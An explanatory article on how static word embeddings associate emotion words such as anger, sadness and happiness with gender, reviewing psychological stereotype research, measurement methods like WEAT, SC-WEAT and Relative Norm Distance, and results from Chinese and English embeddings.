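# Gender associations of emotion words in static word embeddings, and whether debiasing should remove them

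## What are word embeddings, and what do people believe about gender and emotion?

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. A computer program learns the vectors from which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. People write about men and women differently, and the vectors reflect these differences. For example, "nurse" tends to lie closer to "she", and "carpenter" closer to "he". Words for emotions such as anger, fear, joy and sadness can lean the same way. Since about 2016, computer scientists have worked on debiasing, which means changing the vectors to shrink or remove such leanings. Emotion words are a difficult case for debiasing. Psychologists have documented old and strong beliefs about which emotions each sex feels, so the lean looks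 like a stereotype, but it may also hold information about how people write, and conceivably about how they feel.

### How a program learns a word from its neighbours

A program learns word vectors, which are usually lists of 200 to 500 numbers, by guessing missing words in text. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), an introduction for social psychologists, gives the example of the headline "ICE arrests 128 illegal ___ in Calif". The program guesses from candidates that include "immigrants", "refugees" and "foreigners", then adjusts its numbers slightly so that the right answer would score higher next time. After many millions of these corrections, "immigrants" and "refugees" have similar vectors because they fit the same gaps, even though the program was never given a definition of either word. Two words can also have similar vectors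 without appearing together, as synonyms often do even though they seldom share a sentence.

Three programs produced most of the embeddings that researchers have studied. The oldest is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. In its best-known version it takes a word and one of its neighbours in the text, and raises the dot product of their vectors (multiply the matching entries, then add up the results). At the same time it lowers the dot product between the word and a handful of words drawn at random. For a word vector w, a true neighbour c and random words n, training pushes up the quantity

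log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · n), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

GloVe, from Stanford in 2014, first counts how often each word j occurs near each word i in the whole text, a number written X_ij. It then looks for vectors w and c and constants b that make w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j as close as possible to log X_ij, with less weight on rare pairs. Its method differs from word2vec's, but both learn from which words occur within a few places of each other.

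Facebook's fastText, from 2016, is trained like word2vec but builds each word's vector by adding up vectors for short runs of letters. The vector for "anger", for example, includes those for "ang", "nge" and "ger". fastText can therefore build vectors for word forms that were not in its training data, which helps in languages with many endings, such as Hindi and Marathi. One drawback is that "danger" contains the same three runs of letters, so the two words share part of their vectors whatever their contexts.

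All three programs give each word one vector for all its uses. "Fear" the noun and "fear" the verb share a vector, and so do "blue" the colour and "blue" the mood.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Take vectors with only two entries. (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, although one is twice as long. (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3), at right angles, score 0. Ignoring length is useful, because a vector's length depends partly on how common the word is. Durrheim and colleagues gloss the scale as running from −1 for opposite meaning to 1 for identical meaning. That is handy shorthand, but it misleads for emotion words. "Joy" and "sorrow" are opposites, yet both fit the gap in "she wept with ___", and words that fit the same gaps get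 similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures likeness of use.

Static embeddings are no longer the standard tool. *Is She Even Relevant* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) notes that most modern language technology uses the Transformer, a kind of neural network that computes a new vector for a word each time it occurs, based on the rest of the sentence. Chatbots use it, as does BERT, an influential model that Google published in 2018. Gender associations persist in these context-dependent vectors. Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and fed it short sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). The model's vector for a stereotypically male profession often stayed on the male side even with "she" two or three words away.

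The older tables are still used where computing power is short, as in text search and classification on small machines, and above all in research that treats text as evidence about a culture. For that research, having one vector per word is an advantage. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study in which the political scientist Emma Rodman trained word2vec on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. "Social" moved away from "equality" between 1855 and 1955, as writers stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism in debates about racial segregation, and moved back by 2016, when writers were discussing economic relations instead. A Transformer would have produced a separate vector for every occurrence of "equality", and Rodman would have had to decide how to combine them. Even the newest work on Transformers builds on the older research. Klein and colleagues, for example,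 adapted their method of measuring gender from one that other researchers had developed for static embeddings.

### What people expect men and women to feel

In *Stereotypes of emotion in men and women*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett summarises research on what people believe about gender and emotion. People believe that happiness, embarrassment, surprise, sadness, fear, shame and guilt occur more in women, and that anger, contempt and pride occur more in men. They also believe that women are more emotional overall. Brescoll (2016) reports that beliefs about women's greater expressiveness are often two to four times as large as other common beliefs about how the sexes differ in personality.

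Barrett's list rests on two papers from 2000. In the first, Plant, Hyde, Keltner and Devine asked participants how often women and men experience and express each of 19 emotions. Participants said women experience and express most of them more often, including sadness, fear and sympathy, and said the same of men for anger and pride. The same team then showed people photographs of adults whose faces mixed anger with sadness. Viewers saw more sadness and less anger in the women's faces than in the men's. Even when a woman posed plain anger, they rated the expression as a blend of anger and sadness. I think results like the second matter more in any stereotype research, because people answering a questionnaire may repeat what everyone says, while people shown a photograph are asked only what they see.

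In the other paper, Hess and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, participants predicted how men and women in general would react to a series of hypothetical events. In the second, they predicted their own reactions. In the third, they wrote about an emotional event from their own lives. In all three, sadness in response to bad events was reported more for women than for men. Women may in fact react with sadness more often, or people may use the same belief about gender to predict and remember their own feelings as they use to judge other people's.

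One explanation for the belief that women are more emotional than men is that social pressure teaches men to hide what they feel, so women look emotional by comparison. This can only be part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for why people expect more anger, contempt and pride from men. Expressing these emotions asserts power over somebody, which is probably a better clue to where the beliefs come from.

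The most famous experiment in this field is also one of the least reliable. Condry and Condry (1976), in *Sex Differences*, had 204 men and women rate the same infant's reactions to four arousing stimuli. Half of the raters believed the infant was a boy and half a girl. When the reaction was ambiguous, raters tended to see anger in the "boy" and fear in the "girl". Herbert, Sun and colleagues still cite this result in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* to introduce their tests of how language models attribute emotion. But when Steuer and colleagues repeated part of the design in 2010, the label made no difference to the ratings, and Miller (2019) did not find the anger and fear pattern either. When Plant and her co-authors showed expectant parents a video of an infant whose expression mixed anger and sadness, only the men who held strong stereotypes interpreted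 it in line with the stated sex. These results fit Barrett's summary that adults apply the stereotype inconsistently to infants, consistently to toddlers, and more strongly as children grow.

People also explain the same emotion differently in women and men. In the two experiments in *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day* (2009), participants saw faces showing emotion and learned what had caused each emotion. They still more often called the women "emotional" and said the men were having a bad day.

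That habit of explanation may have consequences at work. *Anger at work* (Porat and Levy Paluck, 2024) describes an experiment by Larissa Tiedens (2001) in which 91 business students watched a job applicant recall a bad episode in his last job and say that it had made him either angry or sad. The students liked the sad man better and were more willing to hire him, but they judged the angry man more competent and assigned him more status and higher pay. *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead* (Brescoll and Uhlmann, 2008) extended the comparison to women. Judges again gave angry men more status than sad men, but both male and female judges gave angry women less status than angry men. A female chief executive lost status by showing anger, just as a female trainee did. Judges attributed the women's anger to character ("she is an angry person") and the men's to circumstances. When the researchers supplied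 an outside cause for the anger, the gender difference disappeared.

Later attempts to reproduce the penalty for women's anger at work have had conflicting results. Marshburn and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race*, found it again for women of several races. *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger*, a set of studies from the period of the #MeToo movement, was meant to build on the 2008 result but found the opposite.

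The largest challenge comes from Porat and Levy Paluck, who ran four experiments with 3,852 participants and preregistered their predictions and analyses. In the first, 803 people read about a colleague, John or Amanda, who reacts with anger or sadness when somebody opens a laptop in a meeting. On an 11-point scale, they thought the angry colleague deserved less status than the sad one (5.58 against 6.37), although they guessed that the angry one already held a higher position. The second experiment added a colleague who showed no emotion, and participants again gave the angry one the lowest status. In the third, a job interview modelled on the classic studies, participants neither penalized nor rewarded anger. Whether the angry person was John or Amanda made no difference in any of these three experiments.

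Differences in method may explain some of the conflict. Brescoll and Uhlmann used videos, while Porat and Levy Paluck used written scenes, which may make a person's sex less vivid. The older studies were also small. Brescoll and Uhlmann's third study divided 133 participants among six videos, or about 22 per video, while Porat and Levy Paluck aimed for roughly 200 per condition. *Who respects an angry woman* (Tierney, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues, 2025), which Uhlmann co-authored, is a more recent, crowdsourced re-examination of the question. There is good evidence that people expect men to be angrier than women, but much less that women are penalized more than men for showing anger.

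### Belief, text and feeling

"People think men are angrier", "texts link anger with men" and "men are angrier" are three separate claims that need different evidence. Plant and her co-authors tested the first by asking people what they believed. Embeddings provide evidence for the second, because they record patterns in text. Testing the third requires other methods, such as asking women and men what they feel at the moment they feel it. Barrett notes that sex differences common in general self-descriptions rarely appear in these in-the-moment reports.

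A pattern in text may not match what people believe or what is true. Writers may leave out what they take for granted and remark on what surprises them, so a text could mention angry women often because its author finds them unusual. Patterns also depend on which texts are chosen. Durrheim and colleagues trained an embedding on South African newspaper articles containing the word "foreigner", and found "foreigners" near words for violence, xenophobia, citizenship and asylum, but not near "travel" or "food". These associations are good evidence about news coverage but poor evidence about the daily lives of most foreigners in South Africa.

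A reader also cannot tell from the closeness of "foreigners" to violence whether the articles describe foreigners as attackers or as victims. Emotion words are especially prone to this problem, because an emotion often involves both a person who feels it and a person at whom it is aimed. "The woman feared the man" and "the man feared the woman" contain exactly the same words, and a program that learns only from which words occur near each other can hardly tell who was afraid. For this reason, the neutral term "gender association" is better than "bias" for what an embedding contains. It means only that a word lies closer to masculine words than to feminine ones, or the reverse.

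## How is the gender association of an emotion word measured?

To find out whether "anger" lies closer to masculine or feminine words, a researcher needs masculine and feminine words to compare it with, a list of words that count as anger, and a formula that turns the vectors into a number. Research groups have made these choices differently, and the same gender association can be positive under one group's formula and negative under another's.

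### The word lists

Researchers call the masculine and feminine words gender seed words, and mostly choose pronouns and words for relatives. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022), the feminine seeds are "female", "she", "her", "hers", "woman", "girl", "daughter" and "sister". The masculine seeds are "male", "he", "him", "his", "man", "boy", "son" and "brother". *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) uses 20 words per gender, including plurals and words for aunts and nephews.

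Relying on a single pair of seed words is risky because common words have other uses. "Man" can mean humankind, and it is also an exclamation ("oh man!") and a verb ("man the station"). Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, therefore tested ten pairs. They asked online workers to suggest words that are masculine or feminine by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing", and then checked which member of each seed pair lay closer to each suggested word. With "she" and "he", 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical words fell on the expected side. The corresponding figures were 75% and 87% for "Mary" and "John", and 84% and 75% for "female" and "male".

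The most useful English lists of emotion words come from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). They compiled the lists to test programs that rate the feeling in a text, and took the words from the Resentment, Fear, Cheerfulness and Dejection categories of Roget's Thesaurus.

| Emotion | Words for a person's state | Words for a situation or event |
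|---|---|---|
| Anger | angry, annoyed, enraged, furious, irritated | annoying, displeasing, irritating, outrageous, vexing |
| Fear | anxious, discouraged, fearful, scared, terrified | dreadful, horrible, shocking, terrifying, threatening |
| Joy | ecstatic, excited, glad, happy, relieved | amazing, funny, great, hilarious, wonderful |
| Sadness | depressed, devastated, disappointed, miserable, sad | depressing, gloomy, grim, heartbreaking, serious |

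Some of these choices are debatable. "Discouraged" is an odd word for fear, and "serious" and "great" have many uses that involve no emotion. The distinction between states and situations also matters for gender. A feminine association for "irritated" would link women to feeling anger, while one for "irritating" would link them to causing it in others, and an average over all ten anger words mixes the two.

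Kirtane and Anand (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, made similar lists for the same four emotions and had five native speakers check them. For Chinese, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Gender Bias in Social Perception and Judgement*, took seven categories from an existing emotion dictionary. The categories differ greatly in size, with 4,858 words for "good" (which includes respect, praise and love) but only 169 for anger and 99 for happiness. Their seed list has 18 pairs, although they report 14 in the text. The list includes both the northern and the southern Chinese words for a mother's parents.

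### Projection onto the gender direction

The simplest way to get a gender score is to subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". Much of what the two words share, such as being a pronoun for one person, cancels out, and the result points from feminine to masculine. Dividing it by its own length gives a gender direction, g. The score of a word w is its projection onto that line:

projection(w) = w · g, where g = (he − she) / ‖he − she‖.

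If w has length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between w and g, so it runs from −1 to 1.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the vectors are he = (0.8, 0.6), she = (−0.8, 0.6), anger = (0.3, 0.954) and joy = (−0.2, 0.98), all of length 1 or very nearly. The difference he − she is (1.6, 0), so g is (1, 0) and a word's projection is its first entry. Anger scores 0.3, which leans masculine, and joy scores −0.2, which leans feminine.

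Cosine similarities show the same associations. For anger and "he", the cosine is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.954, or about 0.81, and for anger and "she" it is about 0.33. For joy, the two cosines are about 0.43 and 0.75. The gap between the cosines is 0.48 for anger and −0.32 for joy. Each gap equals the word's projection multiplied by 1.6, the length of he − she. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that this relation holds for any number of seeds, as long as the direction runs from the average of the feminine unit vectors to the average of the masculine ones. Cosine gaps and projections then rank words in the same order. But the length of the direction differs between embeddings, so a gap of 0.05 may be a strong lean in one embedding and a weak one in another.

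Real scores are much smaller than these. Bolukbasi and colleagues used an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. The projections of 327 occupation words were on average 0.08 from zero.

They also used all ten pairs instead of one. The ten differences (she − he, woman − man and so on) don't point in quite the same direction, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One line accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, and they took it as the gender direction.

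Standard software for principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the vectors it receives. Applied to the ten differences, this removes the part that all the pairs have in common, which is what the researcher wants to keep. The full algorithm of Bolukbasi and colleagues avoids the problem by measuring each word from the midpoint of its own pair, so "he" and "she" supply equal and opposite vectors whose average is already zero. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, use a related calculation on the differences that subtracts no average.

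Different seed words produce a somewhat different gender direction. When Dev and Phillips replaced the word pairs with ten common male and ten common female first names, the new direction had a cosine of 0.809 with the old one, an angle of 36 degrees. One or two unusual pairs can also pull a principal component away from the other pairs, as Schröder and colleagues found with BERT. *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024) describes an alternative, developed by Kozlowski and colleagues, that uses two clusters of words instead of matched pairs. The feminine cluster is "woman", "her", "she", "female" and "girl", and the masculine cluster contains their counterparts.

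The sign of a projection is a matter of convention. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract "he" from "she", so their positive scores are feminine, the reverse of the example above. Principal component analysis finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is positive, so the researcher has to check where "he" falls.

A score of zero is not a natural neutral point either. In the Google News embedding, both "male" and "female" have feminine scores, with "female" scoring further from zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the reason. A slightly feminine score for "fear" is therefore weak evidence that the word is associated with women. It is safer to say that one emotion word scores as more masculine than another.

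### WEAT: comparing two sets of words

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, makes such a comparison directly. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. To apply WEAT to emotions, a researcher might let X be a set of anger words, Y an equally large set of sadness words, A the masculine seeds and B the feminine seeds. Each emotion word first gets a cosine gap:

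s(w) = (mean cosine of w with A) − (mean cosine of w with B).

The effect size is then

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A positive d means that the anger words are closer to the masculine seeds than the sadness words are. To judge whether chance could produce the result, the researcher regroups the emotion words into two sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the original. Five anger words and five sadness words allow 252 groupings. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan warn that the resulting probabilities don't have the same meaning as in psychology, because the "subjects" are words, not people.

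WEAT results don't show where either set lies on its own. Suppose two anger words have gaps of 0.10 and 0.12, and two sadness words have gaps of 0.02 and 0.04. All four lean masculine, yet d is about 1.9, which a reader could mistake for evidence that sadness is feminine. A reader could also mistake a d of 0 for evidence that the words have no gender association. If each set contains one word at 0.10 and one at −0.10, d is exactly 0 although every word leans masculine or feminine.

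Schröder and colleagues prove that d lies between −2 and 2. It reaches those limits when all the words in X have one gap and all the words in Y have another, even if the two gaps are nearly equal. The less the words vary within each set, the larger the effect size. In an experiment on job titles with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they found a lower effect size for a selection in which the stereotypically male and female jobs were more clearly separated. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming that an association exists, but not for measuring its strength. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

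The choice of word sets can also hide gender associations. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) tested male and female names against positive and negative emotion words and found no clear difference. Particular emotions could still have gender associations that cancel out within a list. For example, anger and sadness are both negative, but people expect anger more from men and sadness more from women.

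### SC-WEAT: scoring one word

The single-category version, SC-WEAT, gives a score to each word separately. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan had already used its formula in 2017 under another name, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test:

ES(w) = (mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B) / (standard deviation of the cosines of w with all the seeds).

In the 2022 study, A is the feminine set, so a positive score indicates a feminine association. Caliskan and colleagues call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the convention for Cohen's d, a standard measure in psychology of the difference between two groups.

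A large effect need not be a large gap. Suppose an emotion word has cosines of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 with three feminine seeds, and of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 with three masculine seeds. The means are 0.25 and 0.35, a difference of only −0.10. The six cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.071, so the effect size is −0.10 / 0.071, or about −1.4, far beyond the threshold for "large". (This is the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of values. Dividing by six instead would give −1.55.)

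If the cosines are more spread out, at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45 for the feminine seeds and 0.15, 0.35 and 0.55 for the masculine ones, the gap is still −0.10, but the effect size shrinks to about −0.53. If they are closer together, at 0.290, 0.295 and 0.300 for the feminine seeds and 0.300, 0.305 and 0.310 for the masculine ones, the gap is only −0.01, but the effect size is back at −1.4. SC-WEAT mostly measures how consistently one gender's seeds are closer to the word than the other's. This consistency is useful to know because a gender association that depends on one odd seed is probably an accident. But ranking emotions by effect size may give a different order from ranking them by the gap.

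The formula needs many seeds for the same reason. With only "he" and "she", the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the gap, so dividing the gap by it gives every word that leans at all a score of either −1.4 or +1.4. In the invented example, anger would score −1.4 and joy +1.4, although anger leans one and a half times as far as joy. Caliskan and colleagues require at least eight seeds per gender.

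The comparison with Cohen's d is only approximate. Cohen's d divides by the spread within each group, while SC-WEAT divides by the spread of all the cosines, which includes the gap between the groups. For the cosines in the first example, Cohen's d would be −2.0 instead of −1.4. The two measures nearly agree for small effects, but Cohen's d has no limit, while SC-WEAT must fall between −2 and 2.

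### Relative Norm Distance

Relative Norm Distance, or RND, uses distances in place of angles. Garg and colleagues average the masculine seeds into one vector, m, and the feminine seeds into another, f. They then compare each word p with both and add up the results:

RND = Σ (‖p − m‖ − ‖p − f‖).

When the masculine mean m comes first, as in Kirtane and Anand's version for Hindi and Marathi, a word further from m than from f adds a positive amount, so positive scores are feminine. The score has no fixed range, and 0 means no net lean. Garg and colleagues first scale every word vector to length 1. Using distances or cosines then makes little difference. For gender, the two versions of the score correlated at 0.99 or more in all four of their comparisons.

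In the invented example, anger is 0.61 from "he" and 1.16 from "she", and contributes −0.54. Joy is 1.07 from "he" and 0.71 from "she", and contributes +0.36. The RND of the two words together is −0.18, which is closer to zero than either word's contribution. Replacing joy with the mirror image of anger, (−0.3, 0.954), would make the total exactly 0. A list of emotion words can therefore score 0 either because no word leans toward a gender or because strong leanings in opposite directions cancel out. Summing the absolute differences would prevent this, but the total would no longer show which gender the words lean toward.

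Kirtane and Anand describe a higher RND as more bias and 0 as the goal, but they don't discuss which gender a positive value favours, so readers have to work that out from the formula. Because RND is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of words. A list of 40 words gets four times the score of a list of 10 with the same average lean. Garg and colleagues describe an average in their text, but their formula is a sum.

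RND can also mislead because m and f can differ in length. An average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1, and the less the seeds resemble each other, the shorter it gets. Suppose m has length 0.7, f has length 0.6, and a word's unit vector is at right angles to both. Its cosine with each is 0, so by cosine the word has no gender association. But it lies 1.22 from m and 1.17 from f, so by RND it is slightly feminine.

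### The Embedding Coherence Test

Dev and Phillips designed the Embedding Coherence Test, or ECT, to check whether debiasing has worked. It uses the same averages, m and f. The researcher ranks a list of words by their cosine similarity to m, ranks the same words again by their similarity to f, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For k words without ties, this is

ECT = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (k (k² − 1)),

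where D is the difference between a word's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. Dev and Phillips used a list of professions. Kirtane and Anand applied the test to each of their four emotion lists.

Suppose the five English words for an angry state, ranked by similarity to m, are furious, angry, enraged, annoyed, irritated. Ranked by similarity to f, they are angry, furious, enraged, irritated, annoyed. Four words each move by one place, so Σ D² is 4 and the ECT is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

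That 0.8 doesn't show whether anger leans masculine or feminine, because swapping m and f leaves the score unchanged. The ECT also doesn't detect a lean that all the words share. If every anger word were 0.2 closer to m than to f, the two rankings would be the same and the ECT would be a perfect 1. Conversely, three words with cosines of 0.302, 0.301 and 0.300 to m, and of 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302 to f, would score −1, although no word's two cosines differ by more than 0.002. A low ECT for a list of anger words shows that the words rank differently by similarity to m than by similarity to f. It is not evidence that anger as a whole is associated with one gender.

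### The odds-ratio score for Chinese

Li and colleagues worked with a word2vec embedding trained on Baidu's online encyclopedia, and divided similarities where other researchers subtract them. For each word w, they calculate the mean cosine with the masculine seeds, S_m(w), and with the feminine seeds, S_f(w). They divide each by its total over the whole vocabulary, and then take the ratio:

OR(w) = [S_m(w) / Σ S_m] / [S_f(w) / Σ S_f].

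A value above 1 means that the word has a larger share of the vocabulary's total masculine similarity than of the vocabulary's total feminine similarity. If anger and joy from the invented example were the whole vocabulary, anger would have 65% of the masculine total and 31% of the feminine total, so its ratio would be about 2.1. The ratio for joy would be about 0.5.

This compares each word with the average word. If most of the vocabulary leans masculine, a word that leans masculine to the usual degree scores about 1, and a word with equal cosines to both genders scores as feminine. This may help in studying emotions because it corrects for a lean unrelated to emotion.

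Division also makes the score more sensitive to small differences when the cosines are close to zero. Cosines of 0.42 and 0.40 have a ratio of 1.05, while cosines of 0.03 and 0.01, which also differ by 0.02, have a ratio of 3. Li and colleagues removed words more than three standard deviations from the mean, which left 12,251 of 12,376 words.

Finally, they rescaled the scores to run from −1 (most feminine) to 1 (most masculine), which reverses the sign used in SC-WEAT. They don't explain how they chose the zero point. The usual method puts it halfway between the lowest and highest scores, which may not correspond to a ratio of 1. If the ratios ran from 0.7 to 1.5, the halfway point would be 1.1, and a word with a slightly masculine ratio of 1.05 would get a feminine score of about −0.13. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the words, so the Chinese scores are better evidence of which of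 two emotions is more masculine than of whether an emotion with a score near zero leans masculine or feminine.

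## Which emotions lean masculine and which feminine?

In most of the evidence from static embeddings, anger leans masculine and sadness leans feminine, though only slightly. Happiness leans feminine in Chinese and is close to neutral in English. The results for fear are too few and too weak to show a lean either way. The most direct evidence comes from Chinese, where researchers scored whole categories of emotion words. In English, most researchers have measured something related, such as whether pleasant words lean feminine.

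### Seven categories of emotion in Chinese

Li and colleagues averaged their word scores, which run from −1 (most feminine) to 1 (most masculine), within each emotion category.

| Category | Number of words | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 4,694 | 0.030 |
| Anger | 169 | 0.025 |
| Good (respect, praise, love and so on) | 4,858 | −0.003 |
| Fear | 538 | −0.025 |
| Astonishment | 976 | −0.083 |
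| Sadness | 917 | −0.089 |
| Happiness | 99 | −0.130 |

The order fits the beliefs about women and men that Barrett summarises. Li and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Flekova and colleagues, in which people guessed the gender of unknown Twitter users. Anger in a tweet made them most confident that the author was a man, and happiness made them most confident that the author was a woman.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean score for every category of emotion is near the centre. Disgust and happiness, the two furthest apart, differ by 0.16, and anger and fear differ by 0.05. The words at the ends of the scale, such as "invincible" (1), "defend to the death" (0.99), "fairy" (−0.98) and "bloom" (−1), don't name emotions.

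The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, so it is safer to compare each category with the average word. Based on the figures in the table, the average for the whole vocabulary is about −0.005. Anger is 0.030 to the masculine side of that average, and fear is 0.020 to the feminine side. Happiness is 0.125 to the feminine side, about four times as far from the average as anger. Sadness also leans feminine by more than anger leans masculine, although male anger may be the best-known part of the stereotype.

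Li and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether chance could explain the differences. It ranks all the words from most feminine to most masculine, then checks whether the categories' ranks differ more than they would if the words had been sorted into categories at random. The test suits categories that differ greatly in size and spread, as these do. Disgust and anger differed significantly from the other emotions, and so did sadness and happiness (p < 0.05). It is very unlikely that every pair differed significantly, since the means for sadness and astonishment are only 0.006 apart.

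The two smallest categories, happiness and anger, matter most for the stereotype. If the scores within each category had a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of the 169 anger words would have a standard error of about 0.019, putting anger only about one and a half standard errors from the average word. The average of the 99 happiness words would have a standard error of 0.025, putting happiness five standard errors away. The result for happiness would therefore be much more reliable, even though it is based on fewer words.

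The disgust category contains 38% of all the words, far more than any language has for the feeling of disgust, so it must include many words of disapproval. Li and colleagues conclude that Chinese texts present men as "easily-disgusted". But if a word like "despicable" lies near masculine words, the men are probably the targets of disgust rather than the people feeling it. The category's size may also explain their finding that negative words lean masculine (0.034) and positive words feminine (−0.017), since disgust has enough words to outweigh sadness and fear, which are also negative but lean feminine.

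Word class may also contribute. Verbs averaged 0.022, nouns 0.003 and adjectives −0.064, and the gap between verbs and adjectives is larger than the gap between anger and fear. If the happiness and sadness lists contain more adjectives than the anger list, some of their feminine lean comes from adjectives leaning feminine in general. Li and colleagues analysed word class and emotion separately, so their averages can't rule this out.

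### "Happy", "sad" and other English words

No published study appears to have scored anger, fear, joy and sadness separately in an English static embedding. Kirtane and Anand scored those four emotions in Hindi and Marathi as part of a debiasing attempt. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) reports that large language models reproduced the full stereotype, linking women with sadness, fear and joy, and men with anger and pride. However, those models work very differently from static embeddings, so their answers are a poor guide to the associations in English word vectors.

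The closest to a direct English result comes from a study of colour words. In *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases*, Jonauskaite, Sutton and colleagues (2021) tested whether words such as "pink" and "blue" are gendered in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and newswire articles. They included "happy" and "sad" only as reference points for pleasantness, but also calculated their gender scores. Each score is a word's average cosine similarity to masculine words minus its average similarity to feminine words, so a positive score means the word leans masculine. To show what counts as a large score, they also scored the 100,000 most frequent words in the embedding.

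| Word | Gender score | Percentage of the 100,000 words with a lower (more feminine) score |
|---|---|---|
| priest | 0.142 | 98 |
| blue | 0.027 | 60 |
| happy | 0.009 | 49 |
| purple | −0.039 | 21 |
| sad | −0.065 | 11 |
| pink | −0.140 | 2 |
| nun | −0.159 | 1 |

"Happy" is almost exactly in the middle of the vocabulary when words are ranked from masculine to feminine. "Sad" leans feminine, more than "purple" but less than half as much as "pink". Jonauskaite and colleagues counted a word as strongly gendered only if it fell in the outer 5% at either end, which "sad" does not.

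The score for "happy" is based on its similarity to the masculine average (0.381) and to the feminine average (0.372). Both similarities are higher than for 99% of the vocabulary. Writers mostly use "happy" about people, so the word lies close to both "he" and "she". Looking only at its similarity to feminine words would make "happy" seem strongly feminine.

Happiness is the most feminine emotion in Chinese but neutral in English. One English adjective is a weak basis for comparison with 99 Chinese words, and the texts also differ. In newswire, many of the people described as "happy" may be football managers and finance ministers pleased with a result, which would move the word closer to "he".

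The appendix to the study by Caliskan and colleagues contains a few more English emotion words. It lists the 1,000 most frequent words that had a statistically significant feminine association, with an effect size of at least 0.5, in a larger GloVe embedding. It also has a matching masculine list, and a clustering program sorted each list into groups of similar words. The feminine list includes "depressed", "depression", "distress", "stressful" and "emotionally". The program grouped these with "therapist", "cancer", "marriage" and "pregnancy", so their feminine lean may come largely from writing about health and family life. "Adore", "delightful" and "passionate" are also on the feminine list. The masculine list includes "terror", but in a group with "terrorist", "troops" and "Iraq", where it has little to do with feeling afraid.

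The feminine list includes "Joy", capitalised, in a group of women's names such as Joan and Judy. This embedding keeps capitalised words separate, so the name and the emotion have different vectors. In an embedding that lowercases all text, they would share a vector, and "joy" would lean feminine partly because some women are called Joy.

"Happy", "sad", "angry" and "fear" are on neither list. They are common words, so the most likely reason is that their associations fell below the threshold. "Angry" may instead have been too infrequent to make the masculine list. The vocabulary as a whole leans masculine. Of the 10,000 most frequent words, 2,686 have a masculine effect size above 0.5 and only 1,229 have a feminine one, so a word has to be more frequent to make the masculine list.

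### Pleasantness, activation and control

In Chinese, happiness and sadness both lean feminine, while anger leans masculine. Pleasantness can't explain this split, because happiness is pleasant and sadness is as unpleasant as anger. Li and colleagues propose that the difference is in activity, since anger and disgust are active emotions, while the happiness and sadness that texts attribute to women are often passive.

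Caliskan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in English with three dimensions of word meaning: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how activated) and dominance (how much in control). The ratings come from Saif Mohammad's lexicon of about 20,000 words, for which raters picked the highest and lowest word on each dimension from small groups, such as the most and least pleasant. Caliskan and colleagues calculated a gender effect size for every lexicon word that was also in their embeddings (19,664 in GloVe and 19,665 in fastText). They correlated the ranking by gender with the ranking on each dimension. A positive correlation means that words high on the dimension tend to lean feminine.

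| Dimension | GloVe, all words | fastText, all words | GloVe, words with an effect size of 0.8 or more | fastText, words with an effect size of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.09 |

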